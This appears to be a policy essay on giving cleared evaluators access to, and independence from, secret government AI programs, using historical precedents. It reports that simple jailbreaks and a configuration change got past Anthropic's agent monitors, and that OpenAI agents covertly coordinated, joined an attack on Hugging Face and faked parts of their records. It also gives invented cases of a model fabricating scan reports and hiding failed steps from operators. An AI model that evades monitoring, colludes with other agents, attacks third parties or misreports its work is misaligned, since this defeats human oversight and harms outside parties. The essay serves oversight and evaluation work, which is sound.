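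A secret program could copy the first half of this, because cleared experts can use knowledge they aren't allowed to share to build a tool that they can share. No outside team could have written that list. But the classifier's false alarms appeared only after real people had used it, and the NNSA looked at one kind of danger in a model that the public was already testing for other dangers.

### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

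In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site testing the preferred format for outside evaluation but "currently unfeasible". METR did on-site testing a year later, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents for misbehavior.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) summarizes what the METR researcher found. The monitoring covered only traffic that Anthropic's software recognized as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool, and changing one setting on the computer could make an agent's traffic look like something else. A bug also left subagents, the helpers that an agent launches to do part of a job, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day of hearing about it. Simple jailbreaks reliably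 fooled the AI monitor, even when it had been warned about the attack. METR called the problem with the setting "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know the company's systems, and somebody sending questions to a finished model would probably not have found it.

In July 2026, during a hacking test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let in two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to work out what the agents had done and why.

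The METR team was due to spend two days on site. It started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and by the third visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. METR says both return visits substantially deepened its understanding. If the team had left on schedule, its report would have rested on less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually had, chosen by the company under investigation. There is no sign that OpenAI chose them to mislead, and its own staff were still working out what had happened.

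Even with six days and a cooperative host, the team worked under serious limits:

- It could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.
- It could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for each set of data.
- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. The effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned fixes were out of scope.
- Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did most of the reading. METR describes them as often unreliable and found their work hard to check.
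- The records were imperfect. A little under 10% of the relevant agents' activity was missing, and in about 7% of the transcripts an agent had faked part of the record, though only in small experiments.

Nine OpenAI researchers answered the team's questions in some depth. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute, and switched off the hacking safeguards on the model the team was using for analysis, because they had been interfering with the work. A secret program could truthfully say it had granted evaluators access without giving them this sort of support, but they might then get very little done.

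The investigation also did not try to explain how the agents came to behave this way during training. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an inquiry into these root causes could take weeks or months. For comparison, the June executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a model.

Embedded work has since become more common. METR announced in October that one of its employees and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The same month, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level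 access Sam Altman had promised in September. The companies grant all of this access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

### Seven questions for an embedded team

Charnock and colleagues, writing for companies, set out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle in advance. The last column of the table describes how each of their answers might change in a classified program.

| Question | Their answer for companies | In a secret program |
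|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the model's alignment | Survives if a single approval covers every compartment involved |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents, with the same access as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers | Survives on paper, but need to know works against it |
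| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Survives, and suits the program, because it has to clear fewer people |
| When do assessments happen? | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents or major changes | Survives, if evaluators already have clearances when something goes wrong |
| What terms apply? | Agreed access, security rules, independence and legal protection | Survives in part, because a contract cannot waive the criminal law on secrets |
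| What does the public learn? | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Mostly fails |
| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior official, then the board, and eventually a government body | Needs a new answer, because the government is now the developer |

The second row is the most important. Charnock and colleagues want companies to grant any relevant request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to explain any refusal to the evaluator. Under need-to-know rules, the evaluator has to justify each request, and the manager can refuse by doing nothing. METR's team found the gaps in its data by looking at the data and asking for more, but an evaluator in a compartment may not know there is more to ask for. To keep the default of granting requests, a secret program would have to waive need to know in the evaluators' original authorization, as agencies already do for some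 historians, and require a named official to sign every refusal.

Evaluators would also need more legal protection than a contract can give. A company can promise not to sue testers who follow the agreed rules, but program managers cannot promise that prosecutors will ignore a tester who takes restricted notes out of the building. The authorization would therefore have to specify what evaluators may record, copy and discuss, and with whom. Later sections cover what evaluators may publish and who can act when managers ignore them.

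In other respects, embedded assessment suits a secret program better than it suits a company. Evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, so they don't need to reach the model over the internet from an outside office. This is an advantage because attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Classified buildings already have escorts, locked rooms and rules about phones. The government also has long experience placing inspectors at sites run by others. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at every nuclear power plant.

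Embedded teams also solve a timing problem. An upcoming release prompts most outside testing of commercial models. A secret model may never be released, so nothing would trigger a test, and its first important use might be to help train its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks, such as a misaligned model trying to corrupt the next one, arise from this kind of internal use. An evaluator who arrives after training ends would be too late to observe such an attempt.

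### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

People who offer access to a model often don't specify how deep it goes. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access for testing dangerous abilities into three levels, from questions and answers up to full access to the model's internals, with more information about the model at each level. The table divides access slightly differently because a secret program could grant or withhold staff and records separately.

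| Access | What a tester can do | What the tester can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Ask questions and attack the model, ideally with safeguards off as well as on | That the model can do a particular thing, or that a particular attack works | Whether a clean result means that the model is safe |
| Internal data | Read logs of real use and training records, and test earlier versions of the model | How often a behavior occurs in practice, and whether training rewarded it | Whether the records are complete |
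| Weights | Inspect the model's internal activity, alter it and retrain it | Whether the model is hiding an ability, with much more confidence | Whether it has an aim or backdoor that current methods cannot find |
| Staff | Interview people, attend meetings and watch procedures at work | Whether the other evidence is complete and the written rules match what people do | Anything that the staff do not know or will not say |

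UK AISI's red team broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5 with little more than queries. But a tester who finds no flaws this way learns much less than one who finds some, and Charnock and colleagues note that query-based methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

Internal data can reveal behavior that the finished model no longer shows. While OpenAI was training its o3 model, the share of cases in which the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. If later training had taught the model to stop writing such things down, someone who saw only the final version would have had no reason to worry. Internal records can also show that an accurate figure is misleading. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but its monitors for the models' written reasoning did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

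Tlaie and Farrell describe an arrangement in which testers can run any analysis they like on a model, including its weights, without being able to copy it. This would suit a secret program well, because it could keep the weights on its own computers, have evaluators work at terminals on site, and check what they took out of the building. When Charnock and colleagues published their levels of access in January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried full access of this kind on a closed model, so the first attempt may well run into problems.

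Evaluators need both time and access, and more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. Under Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is enough for most evaluations, yet UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team given the weights and a full set of training records for five days will spend most of that time getting familiar with the material, while a team limited to queries could not search properly for a backdoor even in a year.

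The best direct comparison comes from a game in which Anthropic challenged four teams of people to find an objective it had hidden in a Claude model. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. One game with four teams is weak evidence, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the winning teams had both. But all three used the training data, so a program that gives evaluators only the weights may be withholding the more useful of the two.

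## Running red teams inside compartments

Security officers divide a secret program into compartments to limit what one spy could steal. These divisions could also keep a red team from seeing the training data, even if no one meant to weaken the test, and a flaw in a model may span several compartments.

### One flaw in three compartments

The flaw in this example is invented, though it resembles OpenAI's calculator hacking. A secret program trains its model to defend computer networks. An automated checker grades the practice tasks and is supposed to confirm that the model ran the security scans it reports. Because of a bug, the checker skips this step whenever a file has the word EXERCISE in its header, so about 3,000 tasks reward the model for inventing scans. The model keeps the habit after training. Armed forces hold many exercises, so the word often appears in real work. An attacker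 who discovered the habit could get malicious software past the model by adding the word to a file's header.

A red team has approval to test the model but not to see its training data. It gives the model 400 tasks, and eight of them happen to contain the word because a tester reused an old template. The model invents a scan in six of those eight and none of the other 392, so the team reports a fabrication rate of 1.5%. The six files share dozens of features because they came from the same template. The team could vary these features one at a time, but its two weeks run out before it tests the header, where the word appears. Anyone with the training records could have looked up which practice tasks rewarded invented scans and seen the word in all of them. The developers train the model on the six examples. The next 400 tasks use new templates and produce no invented scans, so the program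 closes the finding.

Another team works in the compartment for military operations and reads logs of real use. It notices that the model finishes its work in half the usual time during exercises, and assumes the exercises are easier. Either team would probably guess the answer if it saw the other's notes, but the two are not allowed to discuss their work and may not even know about each other.

The red team's leader now asks for the training records. The manager in charge of them replies that the finding is closed, without refusing outright. When a place opens on the team, the same manager fills it with a hacking expert instead of an alignment researcher who would have asked about training. This choice is easy to defend, because the model's job is network defense and hacking experts find plenty of faults. After a few such choices, the program has a red team that finds many faults but never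 asks how the model was trained.

Managers can also deal with critics more crudely. In 1985 scientists at the Navy's China Lake weapons center recommended canceling a top-secret missile project called Tacit Rainbow. An assistant secretary of the Navy overruled them, and a scientist who had opposed the project later lost his job, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Paisley Halted Experts’ Attempt to Kill Missile* (1988).

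### The A-12

The A-12 was a stealth bomber for the Navy's aircraft carriers. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the development contract in January 1988 and had to absorb any costs above $4.777 billion. The A-12 was a special access program from the start, meaning it had tighter controls than an ordinary Top Secret program. Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, led an inquiry into why senior officials had learned of the program's troubles so late. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled the program after that inquiry, in January 1991, before any aircraft had flown. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) summarizes the inquiry and agrees with its recommendations.

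Secrecy did keep out reviewers who could have helped. A Pentagon office routinely checked contractors' cost data on large programs, but Abba (2026), a former analyst there, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that it could not do this for the A-12 because the program was so highly classified. The office first got access on March 26, 1990, more than two years after the contract began. Within a day or two its head, Gary Christle, used only the contractors' own monthly reports and data from earlier aircraft to report that development would cost at least $1 billion more than the ceiling. The Inspector General also credited the analysis with finding a year's delay, but the Pentagon's acquisition office replied that the analysis had not covered the schedule.

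Some of the other obstacles were minor. Aviation Week (1990) reported that the program office had stopped sending the Navy a routine performance report because the software for preparing it was on a computer in an uncleared building. In January 1990, government cost reviewers visiting General Dynamics had to hand over their notes for a security check. The contractor lost one set, then concluded that the notes had contained nothing classified.

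But people with access had already identified problems. In July 1989 a Navy cost analyst warned of an overrun of about $200 million, but the program manager gave superiors a lower figure. In a draft budget decision that October, the Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a $500 million overrun and a year's delay. The draft never reached the deputy defense secretary, because the Navy secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it.

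Christle's warning had little more effect. Cheney heard the billion-dollar estimate at a briefing on April 5, 1990, but Betti did not present it as a serious concern. On April 26, Cheney gave Congress a favorable report. On May 31, the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the contractors admitted that they could not finish development within the ceiling.

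Other causes were unrelated to reviewers' access. The plane's composite materials turned out heavier than planned, according to FAS's *A-12 Avenger II*. The contractors also had a reason to sound optimistic, because admitting to an overrun would have reduced their progress payments. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) adds that they seemed reluctant to share technology with each other because they were competing for another aircraft.

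Beach's inquiry concluded that the existing controls would have revealed the problems if managers had operated them properly. This is convincing for the last ten months or so, when several warnings reached people who could have acted, but it understates the harm done by late access. Betti told investigators that Christle was very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new only because secrecy had kept the office out for two years. With routine access, Christle might have seen the trend by the summer of 1989, as the Navy's analyst did, and would have had a record of earlier A-12 estimates. Betti might still have preferred the contractors' assurances. An evaluator who enters a secret AI program in its final month will be at the same disadvantage as Christle.

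Secrecy may have helped cause the engineering trouble. The contractors argued in court that the government had learned how to make stealth aircraft through two other secret programs, the F-117A and the B-2, and had withheld that knowledge from them. The government gave ten members of their legal team access to those programs, including four members at the most sensitive level. At a deposition, a former Navy official then revealed secrets that neither side's team had permission to hear. The courts stopped examining the question, and the Supreme Court left it undecided in 2011, in an opinion available from FindLaw. So engineers in one compartment may have known how to solve a problem that was ruining a program in another.

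### Los Alamos and Livermore

The second precedent, the founding of a second US nuclear weapons laboratory, is more encouraging, though checking the first laboratory's work was not the main reason for it. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and needed competition. The government's scientific advisers worried that a rival would divide the available talent, but Livermore opened in 1952. Its first test bomb, in March 1953, was so weak that it left part of the test tower standing.

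For the next forty years, the two laboratories competed to design new warheads, and nuclear explosions settled many of their arguments. The results were sometimes strikingly different from the best predictions, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). When the United States stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories had to rely much more on criticism of each other's work. It now takes several forms:

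- For the annual report on the stockpile, teams from each laboratory independently assess a type of weapon, using old test data, inspections of stored weapons and computer simulations.
- A red team from all three weapons laboratories, including Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts, looks for serious flaws in those assessments. This has been a legal requirement since 2003. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore take the red team's reports into account in their annual letters to the president.
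- If an inspection finds a fault that could be significant, experts from outside the responsible laboratory review the evidence.
- Cleared outsiders such as JASON review particular subjects, though many of them could not have designed the weapon themselves.

The laboratories often express their confidence as a ratio, Q = M/U, where M is the margin by which a part should exceed its minimum required performance and U is the uncertainty about that margin. Suppose Los Alamos calculates a margin of 10 units and an uncertainty of 4, so Q is 2.5. If Livermore's software gives the same margin but an uncertainty of 8, Q is 1.25, and the laboratories can see that they disagree about the uncertainty. AI testers have no agreed equivalent of this ratio.

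The National Academies found these reviews mostly healthy and said that independent teams using different methods had raised confidence in the weapons. It also found that, except for a few major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a review, who should take part or what to do with the findings. Sandia had written guidance but brought in too few outsiders. The panel's favorable verdict should carry slightly less weight because, although its members all held clearances, they relied on the laboratories to choose speakers and topics, and senior managers from all three laboratories sat in on the meetings there.

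The worst failure it described was a design contest for a new warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Both teams produced innovative designs, but their experts had no chance to criticize each other's ideas or answer technical criticism before the teams formally presented the designs to officials. The contest was less useful as a result and left deep resentment at the laboratories.

Even good peer review did not fully replace explosive nuclear testing. The United States carried out more than a thousand tests before it stopped, and the weapons laboratories still use the data. A secret AI program would have no comparable record of how the public used its model, though it could run the model as often as it liked, while weapons designers can no longer set off their weapons.

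### Why the rivalry worked

Livermore's staff did not work for Los Alamos, had a professional interest in finding its mistakes, and knew how to do the work they were criticizing. A red team whose members have only attacked finished models would lack that knowledge, so at least one team in a secret AI program needs members who have trained large models and know which shortcuts to suspect.

The laboratories also used separate methods. If both had used the same software, an error in it could have led them to the same wrong answer, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The separation was never complete, because both relied on the same Sandia groups for components such as radars. Two AI red teams could easily weaken their own separation by using the same model to read all their transcripts.

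However, separate staff and tools help only if both sides can examine the same evidence. Otherwise, neither can tell whether a disagreement comes from the facts or from how people interpret them. Compartments tend to separate the teams and also divide the evidence between them. The two teams in the EXERCISE example had different staff and methods, but their independence did no good because each saw only half of the evidence.

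### A procedure for two teams

A secret program could create the useful kind of rivalry in five steps. The team sizes and deadlines are only suggestions.

1. **Set up two teams with different backgrounds.** One might have a dozen people from the weapons laboratories and the NSA, and the other a dozen alignment and interpretability researchers, some of whom have trained large models. Each builds its own tests and chooses its own AI tools, but both use a single archive of training records, logs and model versions. They work separately for six weeks, then exchange drafts and try to refute each other before managers see the results. The program keeps the original drafts, so that a serious finding cannot disappear in the discussion. The overlap between the drafts also helps in estimating what both teams missed.

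2. **Write terms that allow for surprises.** The terms say when testing happens, who takes part and what happens to the findings, which would fill the gaps at Los Alamos and Livermore. They also leave a fifth of each team's time unplanned and let testers follow evidence into any compartment. A tester puzzled by six invented scans could then open the training records without making a new case for access.

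3. **Take access decisions away from the program's managers.** An official outside the program, with approval for every compartment, decides each disputed request within two working days and grants it by default. The same official approves new team members. Managers may object in writing. A legal mandate alone may not be enough. Congress strengthened a Pentagon office in 2016 so that it could oversee Special Operations Command, but GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) found the two still disagreeing about which program information and meetings the office could have. This happened even though GAO was looking at unclassified programs, and it recommended putting the access rules in writing. It also found that eight of the nine programs it selected had not kept required information up to date in an online portal, so the official should check that the records exist as well as who may see them.

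4. **Log every refused request.** Each entry gives the date, the records requested, the reason for refusing and the name of the person who refused. A request that goes unanswered for five working days counts as refused, and so does a reply that the finding is closed. Both teams can read the log, which shows each of them what the other is looking for. The official also counts all requests, because the number of refusals means little without the total.

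5. **Rotate the members.** A third of each team leaves every year. Newcomers may ask about oddities that everyone else has stopped noticing, but they also need time to learn the system, and managers may dismiss them as Betti dismissed Christle. Replacing only a third at a time leaves people on each team whose experience is hard to dismiss. Because clearances are slow, the program would have to choose replacements at least eight months ahead.

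| Step | Security cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | Two dozen testers can see across the whole program, and one spy among them could do great damage | The drafts almost never disagree, or the teams start sharing tools |
| Terms that allow for surprises | Testers read secrets that turn out to be irrelevant | Every finding falls under a heading in the original plan |
| Outside decisions on access | Another office knows where everything is, and may expose an intelligence source by mistake | The official upholds nearly every objection, or decides after the test has ended |
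| Log of refusals | The log would guide a spy to the most sensitive records | Refusals fall to zero while requests also dwindle |
| Rotation | With eight of the 24 testers replaced each year, 56 people have had broad access by the fifth year | Replacements keep coming from the same few offices |

The Manhattan Project faced the same trade-off. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted strict compartments, but Robert Oppenheimer held regular meetings at Los Alamos where scientists could discuss one another's problems. The meetings helped them build the bomb, but also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there who was passing the laboratory's secrets to the Soviet Union.

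A secret AI program could reduce the danger by letting testers read records only on site, logging every file they open and replacing the names of intelligence sources with codes. Managers would still sometimes have good reasons to refuse a request, but they should have to state them. GAO's 1988 report *Special Access Programs* criticized the Pentagon for citing programs' sensitivity without showing that normal security was inadequate. It would help to ask any manager who wants to keep testers away from the training records how many of the program's own engineers can already open them. If several hundred can, giving two dozen carefully monitored testers access would add little risk.

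## Keeping cleared evaluators independent

Testers who can open every record in a program may still hold back what they find if reporting it would end their careers. The China Lake scientist who opposed the Tacit Rainbow missile knew enough to judge it, and later lost his job. Independence from a program has four parts:

- Money: the program cannot cut the evaluators' funding because it dislikes their findings.
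- Career: evaluators can report bad news without losing their jobs, their clearances or their chances of future work.
- Judgment: they decide for themselves what counts as a serious flaw.
- Scope: they choose what to test and how, and they decide when they have finished.

An evaluator can have some of these without the others. A tenured professor who spends summers on classified studies has a secure career, but the sponsor may still choose the questions.

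### How a shared mission weakens independence

Suppose a company employs 20 cleared testers and earns 70% of its income from a secret AI program. The testers find that the program's model sometimes hides failed steps from its operators, and they want two more months to find out why. They may feel pressure to drop the request even if the program's managers never threaten them, because everyone at the company knows that most of their salaries depend on a contract that comes up for renewal in June. A commercial evaluator who falls out with one developer can go to another, but there may be only one secret program, and the testers cannot show their best work to anyone outside it.

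The government can also take away a tester's clearance. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and judges have mostly declined to review such decisions since. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had run the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, a security company. A tester thinking of signing a harsh report might therefore worry about colleagues' jobs as well as their own.

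Cleared evaluators' judgment can become less independent even when nobody pressures them. Most researchers who object to military AI never apply, so those who join probably think the program is necessary. They may find it easier to imagine a Chinese spy than a model with a hidden objective. If ten of them agree that a risk is small, that is weaker evidence than the same agreement among ten people who disagree about the program.

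The same people will worry a great deal about delay. If they believe a rival is three months behind, they will see a two-month investigation as using up most of the lead. A tester who thinks the concealed failures have a 5% chance of mattering might decide that the country cannot wait, and describe the failures as minor. That decision might be right, but it belongs to the official who decides whether to use the model, and a tester who softens the finding makes it without telling the official.

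### Are insiders franker?

There is a decent argument that sharing the project's mission helps evaluators. They can be blunt in a classified report because it cannot embarrass anyone in the newspapers or move a share price. Managers may also listen more readily to a colleague who wants the project to succeed than to a critic who wants to stop it.

The Vietnam War offers some support for this. In 1967 Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, argued in classified debates that the military was counting only about half of the enemy's forces. A government employee would probably not have said so in public that year. But military commanders resisted a higher total, partly because they expected it to reach the press, and in negotiations between the agencies the CIA's leaders eventually accepted an estimate that left out the disputed village militias.

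Commercial evaluators also depend on the organizations they assess. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, companies to accept standard terms that prevent them from shopping for a friendly auditor, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and companies in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Evaluators who charge nothing still depend on developers for access. Anthropic, for example, did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

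So commercial evaluation already has a dependence problem. But unlike evaluators in a secret program, commercial evaluators can find work elsewhere and can usually test the public version of a model even if its developer stops cooperating. Some of the remedies would also have greater drawbacks in a secret program. If only a couple of hundred cleared people can do the work, making program staff wait two years before becoming evaluators would exclude many of the few who have trained large models.

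### The NSA as judge and customer

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director helps set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that combining these roles concentrates authority without outside validation and leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch errors. This slightly overstates the problem, because the Treasury and Homeland Security departments also help set the threshold, and the director must consult the National Cyber Director and others before designating a model. But none of them can overrule the director, and they all work for the same president. Outsiders cannot check the designations either, because the benchmark is classified. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also lists which models the unpublished framework covers as one of the things still unknown.

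The NSA is also a customer, and the president has told it to adopt the products it is judging. It has a key role in the testing and wants access to all the models, according to Government Executive. In a memorandum issued three days after the order, the president directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

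The NSA might be too strict with commercial models, because designating one leads to a request for up to 30 days of early access, which gives the agency an incentive to set a low threshold. If the NSA ran or used a secret model, it would have the opposite incentive, because finding a serious flaw would delay its own tool. No public evidence shows that the NSA has misjudged a model for either reason, but the assessments are classified, so such evidence would be unlikely to surface.

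### How independent is an FFRDC?

The Federation's proposal to use FFRDCs as third-party assessors follows the example of FedRAMP, a program in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. Cloud companies pay FedRAMP's assessors, whereas the FFRDCs would not need money from AI developers. The Federation accepts that another layer of assessment takes time, but thinks the delay is manageable.

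Federal rules require FFRDCs to work objectively and avoid conflicts of interest. Their agreements can run for up to five years, which gives them some protection if a report annoys the sponsor. But the sponsor assigns the work and decides whether to renew the agreement. One of the Federation's four candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), is sponsored by the NSA. If that center checked the NSA's designations, the agency would be choosing and paying its own reviewer. The other three have sponsors in other parts of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

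A sponsor can also end the work abruptly. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the support that a different IDA center gave the Pentagon's weapons testing office. IDA managed the department's raw test data, so the office's remaining staff lost access to it for about two months, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Hegseth cited efficiency, and there is no sign that an IDA finding provoked him. But an evaluator who lost access to a model this way could not keep looking for flaws in it, whatever the sponsor's reason.

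A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that evaluates a secret program should have a sponsor outside the department running the program. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are FFRDCs, so one of them could check a Pentagon program, and Congress could fund the evaluation directly. The evaluators should also keep their own copy of the data.

### Who runs CAISI

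Collin Burns lasted four days as CAISI's director in April 2026. According to the Daily Signal, the Commerce Department said it had decided to appoint someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. It chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. But MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

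The concern had some basis, because a recent employee of a company that CAISI tests has a conflict of interest. A published waiting period, like the one Brundage and colleagues propose, would have settled the matter before anyone offered him the job. It would also have applied to former employees of every developer, including CAISI's Paul Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI. Without such a rule, the next director cannot know in advance which past employer or opinion will cause offense.

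After Fall resigned, the director of NIST took over as acting head. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, so the change may have been less sudden than it looked.

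In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, carried by ABC News, critics fear that the administration could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. They have a point, because CAISI has had very little influence. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, and that its evaluations apparently had little effect on what the government did.

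But evaluators can have direct access to a powerful official without working for that official. A direct line to the president's advisers would get CAISI's warnings heard, even if the Commerce Department, or preferably Congress, controlled its staff and budget. Transformer argues that putting CAISI into law would help insulate it from politics. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would do so. The Pentagon's weapons testing office has had a basis in law for more than 40 years, and its recent history shows how much protection CAISI could expect.

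### The Pentagon's test director

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons that had gone to troops. The director oversees tests under realistic combat conditions with typical users. The military services still run most of the tests, but the director can send observers and tell Congress when the results are bad.

The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* sets out protections that a secret program's evaluators would want. The director can report bad news directly to the defense secretary without anyone's approval and is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The table compares some other protections with what happened after Hegseth reorganized the office.

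| Protection in law | What happened from May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Enough professional staff to do the job | Authorized civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 in a month, then recovered to 45 by January 2026 |
| A separate statement in the president's budget | The office lost almost 80% of its budget |
| Access to all records the director considers necessary | The right remained, but staff lost the IDA data for about two months and had fewer secure rooms for classified work |
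| The president must tell Congress why he removed a director | The rule did not apply, because Hegseth cut the staff instead |

The post figures come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and the budget figure from Warren's letter.

In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that the office had redundant functions that affected the military's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. This applies the earlier argument about delay to a whole institution. Hegseth expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* agreed the cuts could get weapons into service faster, but saw a risk in losing independent oversight.

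So far GAO's evidence mostly supports the critics. The changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and oversaw some kinds of weapons they did not understand. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, although GAO says several factors contributed. Nobody has yet identified a faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts, but such a failure would probably take years to show up.

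More important for secret AI, GAO also suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require the office to oversee classified programs and others outside the main category of large weapons purchases. Staff were already worried that the services might use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests, and only 15 of about 110 programs on that route were under the office's oversight in February. A secret AI program might escape oversight in the same way. A law setting up its evaluators should therefore define their scope by what the model can do, so that managers cannot avoid oversight by relabeling it.

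The statute did protect the office to some extent. Hegseth's memo targeted functions the law did not require, and the office kept its legal duties and some of its people. Congress then required the secretary, in the 2026 defense act, to request enough money for the office and for FFRDC support. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained in August that the Pentagon was still not meeting these requirements. They also objected that the office had taken its annual reports offline (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The law requires an unclassified version for Congress but does not expressly require the office to publish it. If CAISI's experience were similar, putting it into law would make it hard to abolish but still fairly easy to deprive of money and staff.

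### JASON

JASON, the group of cleared academics, has far weaker legal protection but has been surprisingly hard to silence. Its members choose who joins, draw their salaries from universities and work for several agencies.

The NNSA, one of JASON's sponsors, had argued that repeated refurbishment would gradually reduce confidence in old warheads, which was one of the main reasons for designing a new one. In 2009 JASON reported that it had found no evidence that the accumulated changes had increased the risk. It concluded that existing kinds of refurbishment could keep the warheads going for decades. The directors of the weapons laboratories disputed parts of the report in letters to Congress, but the NNSA kept hiring JASON.

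JASON has had more trouble with the Pentagon. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency and then JASON's main sponsor, wanted it to accept three members chosen by DARPA. JASON refused and DARPA dropped it, but another Pentagon office took over as sponsor within months. In March 2019 the Pentagon told MITRE, which managed JASON's contract, to wind up the work by the end of April, and officials said this made economic sense. The NNSA, which had received the unwelcome report ten years earlier, stepped in with its own contract. That December, Congress directed the Pentagon to seek JASON's advice again.

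JASON survived because its members had other jobs and other agencies were willing to pay for its work. A secret AI program could also use academics part-time, but finding other funders would be harder, since other agencies might not know the program existed. JASON also has much less control over the scope of its work than the Pentagon's test director. It can turn down a question or suggest another, but it cannot demand records, and a study that no agency will pay for usually does not happen.

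### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons from 1947, and in 1954 Congress also told it to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. By the early 1970s these jobs clearly conflicted. The regulators had no research budget of their own, so they relied on the division that developed reactors. Its head, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new kind of reactor over safety research on the existing ones. Small-scale experiments in Idaho then suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. At public hearings in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified about doubts that the commission had played down.

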